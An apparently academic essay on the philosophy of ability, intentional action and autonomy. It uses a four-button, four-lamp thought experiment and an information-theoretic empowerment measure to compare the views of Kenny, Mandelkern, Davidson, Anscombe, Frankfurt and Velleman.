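The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s that ability is not a kind of possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes his example of a pack of cards. Kenny can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but he can't pick a red one on request, or a black one. Possibility works differently, because if it is possible that he picks a red or black card, then it is possible that he picks a red one or it is possible that he picks a black one. The uninformed chooser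 is in Kenny's position, as she can make sure that some lamp lights but can't make sure that a particular lamp does.

Hume's account seems to give the wrong answer for some people who are mistaken. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2023) describes Mirabel, an excellent darts player who sees left and right reversed without realising it. When she aims for the left side of the board she hits the right, and vice versa. On Hume's account she is unable to hit the left side, because she would fail if she tried. That seems wrong, because she would hit it if she aimed for the right. The misinformed chooser could likewise light the red lamp by trying to light a different one.

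Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, revise Hume's account to deal with such cases. On their version, a person can do something if there is some act available to her and she would do the thing if she tried that act. To explain which acts count as available, they use an example very close to the four-button room. Lizzie may press one of 100 buttons. One of them wins a prize, but she doesn't know which. It seems wrong to say she is able to win the prize.

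It seems even more wrong if the stakes are high. Suppose Lizzie is in a falling plane where one button turns on the autopilot and the other 99 ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie says that she can. They would rightly blame her when they found out that she had no idea which button to press. But a bystander who knows the answer to the original puzzle could truthfully say that Lizzie can win, and that she just has to push the seventh button.

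Mandelkern and his co-authors accept both judgments. They propose that an act is available to a person only if she knows that it is a way of getting the result, given some description of her situation. Pressing the seventh button is available to Lizzie if the description contains all the relevant facts, but not if it contains only what she knows. They infer that ability always involves some knowledge of how to do the thing, though in the bystander's sense she may need to know only that the seventh button wins *if* it is the winning button.

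Even in the bystander's sense, not everyone is able to do everything. Suppose two people are throwing darts that are heavier than usual, and neither knows it. Smith, an expert, is able in this sense to hit the bullseye, because he only has to allow for the weight. Susie, a small child, is not, because she would miss even if she knew about the weight. The uninformed chooser is like Smith, because she needs only one fact to succeed.

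Schwarz does not accept that the two meanings come from different bodies of information. He points out that the sentence "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" supplies the missing number and still sounds false. Still, on both accounts, Maisy can open the safe in one sense, but not in the sense that would be useful to someone who needed it opened.

### Lucky success

An uninformed chooser may happen to light the lamp she wants, but on Kenny's view this luck does not mean that she was able to light it. He could never remember how to spell "seize", and although he was right half the time when he guessed, he did not think this meant that he could spell it.

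Mandelkern's later paper defends the opposite view with an argument from probability. Suppose that Susie hits the bullseye about once in every thousand throws. It is natural to say that there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock. If ability required control, that chance would have to be zero, since everyone is sure that Susie has no control over where the dart lands. Nor is it the same as the chance that she will hit the bullseye, which falls to 0.05% if there is only an even chance that she throws at all, while the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1%. Mandelkern concludes that being able to do something on a particular occasion requires only success if one tries, not control. He agrees that one lucky throw does not give Susie a general ability to hit bullseyes.

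In *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, Santorio (2025) restores something like the missing control by suggesting that saying a person can do something presupposes, roughly, that some state of hers is causally sufficient for her doing it. Mandelkern had objected that an earlier version of this proposal would make the question about Susie's chances sound confused, when it does not. Mandelkern's evidence is his own intuitions and some informal polling, so it is not decisive. Even if we accept his objection, the uninformed chooser is not equal to the informed one. By Mandelkern's reasoning, the chance that the uninformed chooser can light the lamp she wants on her next press is one in four, while the informed chooser certainly can.

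### General and specific ability

Philosophers also distinguish general from specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally well-trained tennis players. One is standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and has the specific ability to serve. The other is miles from a court and has no racquet. Her training still gives her the general ability to serve, but she has no opportunity to use it.

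Capacity empowerment, like specific ability, depends on opportunity. Taking away the player's racquet reduces the number of things she can bring about, and so reduces her capacity. But if she lost her knowledge of the game, her capacity would stay the same as long as she could still make the same movements.

Another of the encyclopedia's examples is a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski down a slope but can still teach others how. The uninformed chooser is in the opposite position and has the capacity but lacks the knowledge.

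### Causal and epistemic ability

Logicians describe the uninformed chooser's position more exactly by distinguishing *causal* from *epistemic* ability. A person has the causal ability to bring about a result if some act available to her guarantees it, and the epistemic ability if there is a particular act that she knows guarantees it. *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone picking a card from a full deck that lies face down. She has the causal ability to pick the queen of diamonds, since it is one of the cards she can take, but she lacks the epistemic ability because she doesn't know which card it is.

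The difference is surprisingly hard to put into a formula. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) uses a branch of logic that studies what it is for an agent to "see to it that" ("stit") something is so. Its main example is a pair of betting games. In each, one player puts a coin on the table, heads up or tails up, and the other bets on which side is up. The bettor can see the coin in the open game but not in the hidden game.

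| | She bets heads | She bets tails |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is heads up | She wins | She loses |
| The coin is tails up | She loses | She wins |

Let i be the bettor and φ the statement that she wins. The formula [i stit]φ means that her act guarantees a win, ◇ means "it is possible that", and K with the subscript i means "i knows that". Her causal ability to win is then

◇[i stit]φ

This is true in both games, because whichever way up the coin is, one of her two bets wins. An obvious way to add knowledge is to put K at the front:

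Kᵢ◇[i stit]φ

But this is also true in both games. Even when the bettor can't see the coin, she knows that one of the bets will win. The formula requires only that some bet wins in each situation she considers possible, and it may be a different bet each time. Epistemic ability requires a single bet that wins in all of them. Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Ability and knowledge*, where they say that a person may know that she can guarantee a result without knowing how.

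Moving K inside the possibility sign seems to be what is needed:

◇Kᵢ[i stit]φ

This says that it is possible for the bettor to win knowingly. In Horty and Pacuit's models, it is false in both games, even the open one. In these models, she can know only what is settled before she acts, and her own bet is not, so she never knows which bet she is making. Horty and Pacuit therefore add *action types*. Betting heads when the coin is heads up and betting heads when it is tails up are two different acts of the same type. The bettor has the epistemic ability to win if some type of act wins in every situation she can't rule out. Such a type exists in the open game but not in the hidden game.

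Duijf and colleagues get the same verdicts without the types. They let the bettor know which bet she is making, and the last formula is then true in the open game and false in the hidden one. They also prove that any verdict about epistemic ability in Horty and Pacuit's models can be reproduced in this way, so the two camps agree about who has the ability even though they write the logic differently.

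Four buttons can be wired to four lamps, one each, in 24 ways. In each wiring, some button lights the red lamp, so the uninformed chooser has the causal ability to light it. But no single button lights it in all 24, so she lacks the epistemic ability to light it with one press. If she may press four times, she has the epistemic ability too, because she knows that pressing each button in turn will light the red lamp, after two and a half presses on average.

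Maisy similarly plans to dial every number until the safe opens. At ten seconds per number, this could take her more than 3,000 years. Lizzie, in the falling plane, gets only one attempt. The same lack of knowledge can therefore be a minor nuisance or as much of an obstacle as a locked door, depending on how many attempts a person has and what each one requires.

### Power over an outcome

Suppose a tenant could stop her eviction by filing a form she has never heard of. Does she have the power to stop the eviction? Brey (2007), in *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, distinguishes "power to", the ability to realise an outcome, from "power over", control of a person or thing. The tenant question is about "power to".

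In "Toward a Theory of Social Power" (1972), the philosopher Alvin Goldman held that, roughly, a person has power over an issue if it would turn out whichever way she wanted. By this standard the tenant has no power over the eviction, because she wants to stay and will lose her home anyway. The uninformed chooser has no power over the red lamp, which lights one time in four whether she wants it to or not. Goldman also held that a person has less power over an outcome when obtaining it demands more of her. This applies to people who could find out what they need to know. A tenant who could learn about the form in an afternoon at a library has more power than one who would have to hire a lawyer.

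There is also a good case that the tenant does have power. If her landlord knows about the form, he has a reason to treat her carefully, because she could learn about it from a neighbour and stop the eviction. She only needs to be told about the form, so she is better off than a tenant in a country without one, who would need the law to change. If we say that neither woman has power, we miss this difference.

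Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), distinguished abilities that include knowing how to produce the result from those that do not. He also argued that people ask about power for practical purposes, for moral ones and to evaluate a society, and that the purpose affects which kind of power is relevant. A landlord working out what his tenant might do to him should take the form into account. Someone deciding whether to blame her for letting her family lose their home should not, for the same reason that nobody blames Maisy. Evaluating a legal system may require looking at both kinds of power, because tenants can lose their homes either when a right doesn't exist or when nobody has heard of it, and the two problems call for different reforms.

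Some people don't realise they have power, although they would succeed if they tried. Brey discusses an example from the political theorist Steven Lukes, in which a servant cooks his landlord a good dinner to win favour, though the landlord didn't intend this. Brey says that the landlord has not *exercised* power, which Brey defines as always intentional, but that the dinner results from the power relation between them. The landlord may have no idea how much his servant would do for him. He still has power over his dinner by Goldman's standard, because he would get one if he wanted it and asked. The tenant's ignorance is more serious than the landlord's, because she doesn't know what to ask for.

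Brey's own definition of empowerment is closer to Goldman's view. He describes it as control over one's life, which people gain partly by acquiring the power to achieve their goals better. A form the tenant has never heard of does not help her achieve her goals.

### Ignorance and freedom

Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), defend "negative" accounts of freedom, on which a person is unfree to do something only if other people prevent her from doing it. Suppose a prisoner believes that her cell is locked, but the guard has forgotten to lock it. Nobody is preventing her from leaving, and she could walk out if she tried the door. On a negative account, it is natural to say that she is free to leave but doesn't know it.

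This usefully separates two problems. The prisoner needs information, while the woman in the next cell, whose door really is locked, needs somebody to open it. It also avoids the conclusion that people become less free whenever they forget something.

But the unlocked door is an easy case, because the prisoner would succeed if she tried. Suppose instead that the guard secures the door with a ten-digit combination lock whose dial is inside the cell. The prisoner is physically able to dial the right number. If ignorance never makes a person unfree, it follows that she is free to leave and that such a lock cannot imprison anyone.

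A defender of negative freedom could reply that the guard prevents her from leaving by keeping the number from her. Kramer's distinction between being unfree and merely not being free would support this reply. A person is unfree to do something if other people have made her unable to do it, and merely not free if she is unable for some other reason. The prisoner would then be unfree to leave, while someone who has forgotten the combination of her own safe would merely not be free to open it. This reply is reasonable, but it treats the prisoner as *unable* to leave because she doesn't know the number. It therefore relies on Schwarz's stronger meaning of "can" and gives up the claim that ignorance affects only the use of freedom.

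Michael Garnett argued more generally, in "Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty" (2007), that it makes sense to speak of a quantity of liberty only if ignorance and physical incompetence count as obstacles to it. For example, anyone who can type is physically able to enter the password to any bank account, or to write out a proof that no mathematician has found. If she is free to do all of these things, most of her freedom consists of acts she could never perform on purpose. The argument is especially awkward for Carter, whose book defends measuring how free a person is overall.

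Garnett's side has the stronger argument about the combination lock, and the negative account has the stronger argument about the unlocked door. The cases differ in what the prisoner would have to do to find out how to leave. She could discover that the door is unlocked by turning the handle once, but she could spend the rest of her life trying combinations on the lock.

### Objective and subjective empowerment

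Capacity empowerment measures causal ability. It is 2 bits in the four-button room because each of the four lamps has a button that lights it, even if nobody knows which. Wilson and colleagues call this *objective* empowerment and define it using the true probabilities of each outcome given each action. Using the agent's beliefs about those probabilities instead gives *subjective* empowerment, the control that the agent "believes it has".

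Subjective empowerment does differ between the informed and uninformed choosers. The informed chooser has 2 bits. The uninformed chooser thinks every wiring is equally likely, so she expects each button to light each lamp with probability one quarter. Her prediction is the same whichever button she presses, so her subjective empowerment is 0 bits.

Her empowerment rises as she experiments, if she knows that each button has its own lamp. After one press, she can either light the same lamp again or press one of the other three buttons, which still look alike to her. That gives her two distinguishable options, or 1 bit. After she has tried three buttons, she can work out the fourth by elimination.

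| Number of different buttons tried | Subjective empowerment | Objective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The rise from 1 bit to about 1.58 bits in Wilson and colleagues' maze happens for the same reason, as the cue gives the agent one bit of information about where the cheese is. The researchers sum this up as "knowledge is power" and add that knowledge also depends on power, since an agent stuck in one of the arms can't learn anything by acting.

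Whether the cue also raises objective empowerment depends on what the analyst treats as fixed. The cheese is in one of the arms before the agent looks. If the analyst holds its position fixed, then going left, going right and visiting the cue have three different and certain results, and objective empowerment is about 1.58 bits from the start. Wilson and his co-authors get 1 bit because they average over the two possible positions. For the safe, capacity is 1 bit if the analyst holds the actual combination fixed, but 0 if the analyst averages over every combination the safe might have had, because no number is then more likely to open it than any other. An "objective" figure can therefore reflect somebody's ignorance if the analyst averages over facts that are already settled.

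Neither figure is the "true" empowerment that the researchers would like to measure but cannot yet define in a form they can calculate.

### Confident false beliefs

The misinformed chooser is certain that the labels on her buttons are right. She expects each button to light a different lamp every time, so her subjective empowerment is 2 bits. Her objective empowerment is also 2 bits, but she never gets the lamp she wants, while the uninformed chooser, whose subjective empowerment is 0, gets hers one time in four.

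Wilson and colleagues say that subjective empowerment comes closer to objective empowerment as an agent's beliefs become more accurate. But the two can also be equal when the agent's beliefs are entirely wrong, for example when it is mistaken about which lamp each button lights. Capacity depends on how many different results there are and how reliably the actions produce them, and mixing up the lamps changes neither.

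Comparing the two figures does reveal some other mistakes. If somebody has disconnected the buttons but the chooser still believes they work, she has 2 bits of subjective empowerment and 0 of objective empowerment, a simple case of what psychologists call an illusion of control. If the buttons work but she is convinced that they don't, she has 0 bits of subjective empowerment and 2 of objective empowerment.

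Confidence can also discourage a person from checking. Suppose the agent in the maze is certain that the cheese is on the left when it is on the right. It expects a different result from each of its three actions, so its subjective empowerment is already at its maximum, about 1.58 bits, before it has looked at anything. It also expects to learn nothing from the cue, so if it wants the cheese, it goes straight to the left arm, where it gets the shock and can no longer influence what happens to it.

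## Must people know what they are doing for it to be their action?

When the uninformed chooser presses the third button, the blue lamp comes on. She pressed the button, but it is less clear that lighting the lamp was her action, since she had no idea it would happen. The formula for empowerment doesn't settle this, because it relates a variable A on the person's side to a variable S′ on the world's side, and an analyst may use almost anything as A, including a twitch.

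Suppose the four buttons are on the wall of a ship's cabin, and every large wave throws a passenger against one of them. If he hits each button equally often and the analyst records the button he hits as A, the mutual information between A and the lamps is 2 bits, even though he is only falling. Tsiokos's rule that an action must be something the agent can really control would exclude the falls. Philosophers of action want a fuller account of the difference between what people do and what happens to them, and most base it on what a person intends, knows or guides.

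### One action under several descriptions

The most influential account comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which collects papers he published from 1963 onward. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that the man has done one thing, which has four descriptions. Wanting the light on was his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, which he did unintentionally. The same action can therefore be intentional under one description and unintentional under another.

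For Davidson, an event is a person's action if what she does is intentional under at least one description. Spilling coffee is a man's action if he means to spill it. It is also his action if he means to spill tea but the cup turns out to hold coffee, because he meant to empty the cup. If somebody jiggles his hand, the spill is not his action. Similarly, a naval officer who presses a button to order tea, and so fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the *Bismarck*, but he has not if a wave made him fall against the button.

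By this rule, the passenger in the cabin has not acted, but the uninformed chooser has, because she presses the button intentionally. If she knows that every button lights something, she also lights *a* lamp intentionally. She does not light the blue lamp intentionally, but Davidson would still say that she lit it, just as the man with the switch alerted the prowler.

The misinformed chooser resembles another of Davidson's characters, who boards a plane marked "London" to get to London, England, when the plane is going to London, Ontario. He intentionally boards the plane marked "London", and his reasons explain why, but he does not intentionally board a plane to Ontario. Likewise, the misinformed chooser intentionally presses the button labelled "red" but unintentionally lights whichever lamp it controls.

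Davidson uses the term "accordion effect", borrowed from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for the way we can describe an action as including its consequences. Suppose a queen moves her hand, which empties a vial of poison into the king's ear and kills him. She has then emptied the vial, poisoned the king and killed him. Davidson holds that people only ever move their bodies and "the rest is up to nature", so she didn't have to do anything more after moving her hand. "Killing the king" describes that movement by mentioning the death it caused.

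Other philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, count a separate action for each property, so moving the hand and killing the king are two actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out a drawback of this view, that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has performed three pumpings. The formal measure works with either way of counting, as long as the analyst describes actions separately from their results. If the possible values of A were "lighting the red lamp", "lighting the blue lamp" and so on, A would match the lamps by definition, however they were wired.

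In one respect, Davidson counts more things as a person's doing than the formal measure does. A man who moves his finger also causes events in his brain and stirs molecules of air. Davidson sees no reason to exclude these from the things the man does, although Roderick Chisholm did. The original measure excludes them because the man can't perceive them, and it would also exclude alerting the prowler if the man never found out about him.

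### The right kind of cause

Davidson also holds that an intentional action must have the right cause. A person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards some kind of action, and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. Davidson calls this attitude and belief together her primary reason, and argues that it causes the action. He starts from the fact that people often have reasons they don't act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and also a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he goes for the haircut. On Davidson's account, this is because only the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused him to go.

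Davidson himself found a serious problem with this condition. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he didn't let go intentionally. In a second case, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. This man does act, since he fires the gun, but it seems wrong to say that he intentionally killed his enemy. Philosophers call these cases of deviant causation.

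The same thing could happen in the four-button room. A woman might know the wiring but be so nervous that whenever she thinks of the lamp she wants, her arm jerks and her hand hits the right button. A record of her wishes, her presses and the lamps would be identical to the informed chooser's, and both women would have the same effective empowerment.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs. One requires that an intention be the immediate cause of the movement. Another requires that the movement be sensitive to new information. Someone deliberately letting go would have adjusted if the rope had been stickier, but the climber would not have. For the pigs, a promising repair requires that events roughly follow the person's plan, which did not include a stampede. None of these has won general agreement. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causal route, and Di Nucci (2013),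 in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, recommends giving up the attempt and defining action by control.

Wilson and colleagues adopt Davidson's definition of agency, on which an agent acts intentionally, rationally and explainably when its beliefs and desires cause what it does. They then use empowerment to grade agency as low, intermediate or high, but the definition doesn't determine the grades. Beliefs and desires explain every step that the agent in their maze takes towards the cheese, yet its agency counts as low once it is in the arm with the cheese, because it can't leave. The grade reflects how many different results the agent can still produce, and would be the same if a gust of wind had blown it into that arm.

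### Knowing without looking

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people must know they are doing something to do it intentionally. She identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it asks for the person's reason. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to operate a pump, operates the pump to supply a house with water, and supplies the water, which is poisoned, to kill the people inside. If he was asked why he was doing any of these things and replied, "I was not aware I was doing that," the question would not apply to that action, and he would not be doing it intentionally.

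Anscombe also held that a person acting intentionally knows what he is doing "without observation". You have to look to find out what somebody else is writing on a blackboard, but you don't have to look to know what you are writing. She called this practical knowledge. It sets a standard for the action, so if you write something other than what you meant to write, the mistake is in the writing and not in your idea of what you were doing.

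This clearly separates the informed chooser from the uninformed one. As the informed chooser presses the third button, she can say with her eyes shut that she is lighting the blue lamp. The uninformed chooser has to look, like anyone else in the room, to learn which lamp it is. The original formal measure requires only this second kind of knowledge.

Davidson's best-known objection involves carbon paper, which copies handwriting onto the sheets beneath when the writer presses hard enough. A man presses hard as he writes in order to make ten legible copies. He doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, so he doesn't know that he is making ten. Davidson says that if he is making them, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

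Defenders of Anscombe reply that the answer depends on whether the man gets another try. Normally he can check the copies, and if only five are legible he can write out five more. So he can know that he is making ten copies even though he doesn't know whether this attempt will produce them all, just as a person can know that she is crossing a road before she reaches the other side. If he has only one attempt, as in a copying contest, he doesn't know that he is making ten, but they say his success would then be too accidental to count as intentional.

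A case from John Schwenkler is harder to answer in this way. A man is filling one of many cisterns. He knows that several are broken but not which, and his happens to be sound. He can at best say that he *thinks* he is filling it, yet he seems to be filling it intentionally and is in control of what he is doing. In response, some philosophers have weakened the requirement, so that a person needs only a belief about what she is doing, or knowledge of what she is trying to do.

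The disagreement with Davidson may be smaller than it looks. *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* (Hunter, 2015) argues that Davidson still required a person to know her action under one description that makes it intentional, and denied only that she must know it under every such description. The man with the carbon paper knows that he is pressing hard with a pen, and someone tying her shoelaces knows that she is moving her fingers in whatever way ties them. Anscombe accepted that people often fail to achieve their further aims, and thought mistakes were rare only about the most immediate descriptions of what they do. Hunter also notes that the climber has no practical knowledge of letting go, and wonders why Davidson never used this to deal with the case.

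Both philosophers would therefore accept that the uninformed chooser acts. She knows, without looking, that she is pressing a button.

### Guiding a movement

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt objected that causal accounts distinguish an action from a mere happening only by what came before it. He proposed instead that a person acts when a movement is under her guidance while it takes place.

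Frankfurt first describes purposive movement, which adjusts to compensate for anything that would push it off course. The widening of a person's pupils when the light fades is purposive, but a mechanism in her body guides it, not the person herself. In action, the person guides the movement, though she may not have to make any corrections. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be happy with its speed and direction and never touch the controls. The car still moves under his guidance if he is ready and able to intervene.

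Like the single-minded chooser, the coasting driver has capacity but no effective empowerment, because he could turn the wheel or brake. Frankfurt's theory and capacity empowerment both take account of what a person could do but doesn't. However, capacity requires only that different settings of A have different results, no matter who or what sets A, while Frankfurt requires the driver himself to be keeping watch.

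Guidance does not require reflection or even language. Frankfurt's example is a spider walking across a table. As an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the spider directs the movements of its own legs, and this is a simple form of activity. If a child tied strings to the legs and pulled them in the same pattern, the spider would not be walking. This gives Frankfurt's theory an advantage over Davidson's, which requires beliefs and reasons that a spider may not have.

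Maria Alvarez and John Hyman go further in *Agents and Their Actions* (1998). They argue that some human actions are not intentional under any description, and that even inanimate things can be agents. On this view, a person who idly drums her fingers on the panel of buttons without noticing might be acting. Their view is closer than the others to being as permissive as the formal measure, but it is still about what agents do, and the passenger's falls would not count as presses.

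Frankfurt was writing about bodily movement, but his idea extends naturally to outcomes. The informed chooser guides the lamps as well as her finger, because if she found herself reaching for the wrong button she would move her hand. The uninformed chooser guides her finger to the third button and would correct it if it slipped. She can't guide the lamp in this way, because she doesn't know whether she is on course until it lights.

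### Velleman's missing agent

J. David Velleman raised a different worry in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). In what he called the standard story, a person's desire for an end and her belief about how to achieve it cause an intention, and the intention causes her body to move. He objected that these events all happen inside the person, who herself does nothing.

In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him to sharper and sharper replies, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had produced, without his noticing, a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision had made his replies sharper. His desires caused a decision and the decision caused his words, much as the standard story requires. Still, he could reasonably say that it was his resentment speaking, not him.

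Velleman looked for a part of a person's psychology that could play her role in causing actions, without adding an extra self, and suggested a motive to act in accordance with reasons. *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (Velleman, 2014) argues that acting for a reason depends on action having an aim of its own, shared by all actions. He has connected this aim with a desire to understand oneself. He thinks people want to know what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect of themselves and can make sense of. Critics doubt that everyone has such a desire, and point out that a person whose behaviour surprises her could satisfy it by revising her opinion of herself instead of her behaviour.

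On this account, the uninformed chooser's press is fully her own action. She can make sense of it as trying a button to see what happens, but not as lighting the blue lamp, because she doesn't yet know that the button will do that. The nervous woman whose arm jerks, by contrast, knows exactly which lamp will light and why she wants it, but she takes no part in the movement.

### Guessing the code

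Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. She dials ten digits at random in order to open it, and this happens to unlock the door. Did she open the safe intentionally?

Davidson's writings support both answers. In "Intending" (1978) he says that someone who does one thing with the intention of doing another must believe that by doing the first she will, or probably will, do the second. Maisy does not believe this, since she is only guessing. But the man with the carbon paper does not believe with any confidence that he is succeeding either, and Davidson is sure that he makes his copies intentionally. Gilbert Harman similarly argued that a sniper who fires at a distant soldier, knowing that he will probably miss, kills the soldier intentionally if he succeeds.

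Most philosophers nevertheless deny that a pure guess can be an intentional success. They usually explain this by saying that an intentional success can't be an accident. The sniper uses a skill that makes a hit more likely, and the man filling the cistern uses a good method on a cistern that may be broken. But Maisy has no method that makes her more likely to pick the right number than any wrong one.

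The uninformed chooser is somewhere in between. If the third button happens to light the lamp she wants, she had a one in four chance of succeeding, and most people would call that luck. But if three of the four buttons lit the red lamp, and she knew this but not which three, pressing one to light the red lamp would look very much like filling the cistern. There doesn't seem to be a sharp point at which a guess becomes a method.

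Whether someone acts intentionally depends partly on how many attempts she gets, just as her ability does. If the uninformed chooser may press all four buttons in turn, she lights the red lamp intentionally, because luck determines only when it lights. Anscombe's defenders make the same reply about the man who can check his copies and make more.

Ordinary judgments about luck also vary with what is at stake. In an experiment published in 2003, Joshua Knobe described a poor marksman whose hand slips as he fires and whose wild shot hits the target anyway. When the target was a bull's-eye in a contest, most participants said he had not hit it intentionally. When it was his aunt, whom he wanted to kill for her money, most said he had killed her intentionally. People's use of "intentionally" may depend partly on whether they want to blame someone, so it is weak evidence about control.

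### What the measure counts

Suppose a hundred people of each kind visit the room and press one button each, twenty-five for each of the four buttons. Suppose also that waves throw a hundred passengers against the buttons, again twenty-five for each. The table applies Davidson's account to all of them.

| | Button presses that are actions | Lamps the people lit | Particular lamps they lit intentionally | Effective empowerment |
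|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choosers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 bits |
| Uninformed choosers | 100 | 100 | 0, or about 25 if lucky guesses count | 2 bits |
| Misinformed choosers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Passengers thrown by waves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 bits, if the analyst treats the falls as actions |

Anscombe, Frankfurt and Velleman would agree with the first column, because all three kinds of chooser intend, know about and guide the movement of their fingers. A guidance theorist could object to the second column. If doing something means guiding it, the uninformed choosers pressed a hundred buttons but didn't light any lamps, because the lamps coming on was only an effect of what they did.

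The formal measure takes the presses as given and depends only on how well they match the lamps, so it can't reflect this disagreement. For some purposes that is an advantage. An engineer who wants to know how much damage a toddler could do at a control panel should count everything the buttons do, whatever the toddler understands, and the prowler will react to the light whether or not anyone meant to warn him. But someone who wants to know how much of what happens in the room is the choosers' own doing would need the middle two columns, which have no effect on the 2-bit result.

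## When is a choice a person's own?

The manipulated chooser knows what each button does, wants a particular lamp and lights it intentionally, but a hypnotist planted the wish. If he plants a new wish every night and picks each lamp equally often, her effective empowerment is 2 bits. A record of her wishes, presses and lamps would then look just like the informed chooser's.

Philosophers would ask whether her choice is autonomous. Stoljar's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* (2024) describes autonomy as acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. People often confuse it with agency, the power to make things happen. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on how people interact with computers and found that writers often used the two words interchangeably and rarely defined either. The Stanford Encyclopedia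 of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) also distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom generally concerns whether a person can act on her desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are authentically hers. Theories of autonomy usually require both authenticity and competence, such as the capacity for rational thought and self-control. The manipulated chooser is competent, so whether her choice is autonomous depends on what makes a desire authentic.

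### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as light the red lamp, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. When a person does want a particular desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

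Frankfurt's main examples are addicts who cannot resist the same drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants it not to move him. When it does, Frankfurt thinks the addict can truthfully say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. His will is not free, because he would take the drug even if he came to hate the craving, but Frankfurt holds that he takes it "freely and of his own free will". An addict who never considers which of his desires he wants to win is a "wanton", and Frankfurt does not count him as a person. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* points out that this is a rather stipulative use of "person".

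By Frankfurt's standard, the manipulated chooser is like the unwilling addict if she is dismayed to find herself wanting the red lamp, and like the willing addict if she is glad of it. If the hypnotist also made her glad of it, her choice would be her own. Cyr calls this kind of case a popular objection to any theory that considers only the structure of a person's mind when she acts. If we discovered that brainwashers had recently convinced a man that a terrible deed was the best thing to do, he would seem unfree, however firmly he endorsed it. Frankfurt accepted this consequence of his view. In a passage that Mele (2025) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt wrote that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits with the rest of his mind, then "it makes no difference" to his moral responsibility how he came to have it.

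The coin-flipper can also pass Frankfurt's test. She wants the red lamp, but she acts on her desire to do what the coin shows. If she wants that desire to move her, lighting the blue lamp is her own choice. If she can't stop tossing coins and wishes she could, she is like the unwilling addict. The formal measure gives her 2 bits in both cases.

Frankfurt's theory requires a chooser to know something about her own motives, but not about the buttons. The uninformed and misinformed choosers can both endorse the desire that makes them press a button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that on such accounts a person's higher-order attitudes need not be especially rational or well-informed.

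Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar account in the 1970s, also required "procedural independence", meaning that nobody has shaped the person's reflection through hypnosis, manipulation or similar means. This condition excludes the manipulated chooser, but only by naming manipulation as an exception. The theory still needs a way to tell manipulation from influences that help people think for themselves, such as a good education.

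Critics also ask why second-order desires should have any special authority. If a person's first-order desire needs endorsement because it might not be her own, the endorsement might not be her own either, so it would need a third-order endorsement, which would need a fourth. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists a series of ideas Frankfurt introduced to stop this regress. At first he said that a person could end it by committing herself decisively to a desire. Adrian Piper objected that whether a question remains open "is not a matter one can simply decide". Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe as an absence of restlessness or resistance. Satisfaction stops the regress because it is not a further desire, but a hypnotist could also leave his victim satisfied with a desire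 he had given her.

A person's second-order desires may even be less authentic than her first-order ones. Pomona College notes on Frankfurt's paper contain a prompt to find a case in which someone would be freer acting on her first-order desire. An example might be a girl who wants to study, but whose family has made her so ashamed of this desire that she wishes it would go away.

### Values and reasons

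Gary Watson, in "Free Agency" (1975), replied to Frankfurt that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. He instead distinguished wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, people act freely when they do what they judge worth doing, and unfreely when some other motive leads them to act against that judgment.

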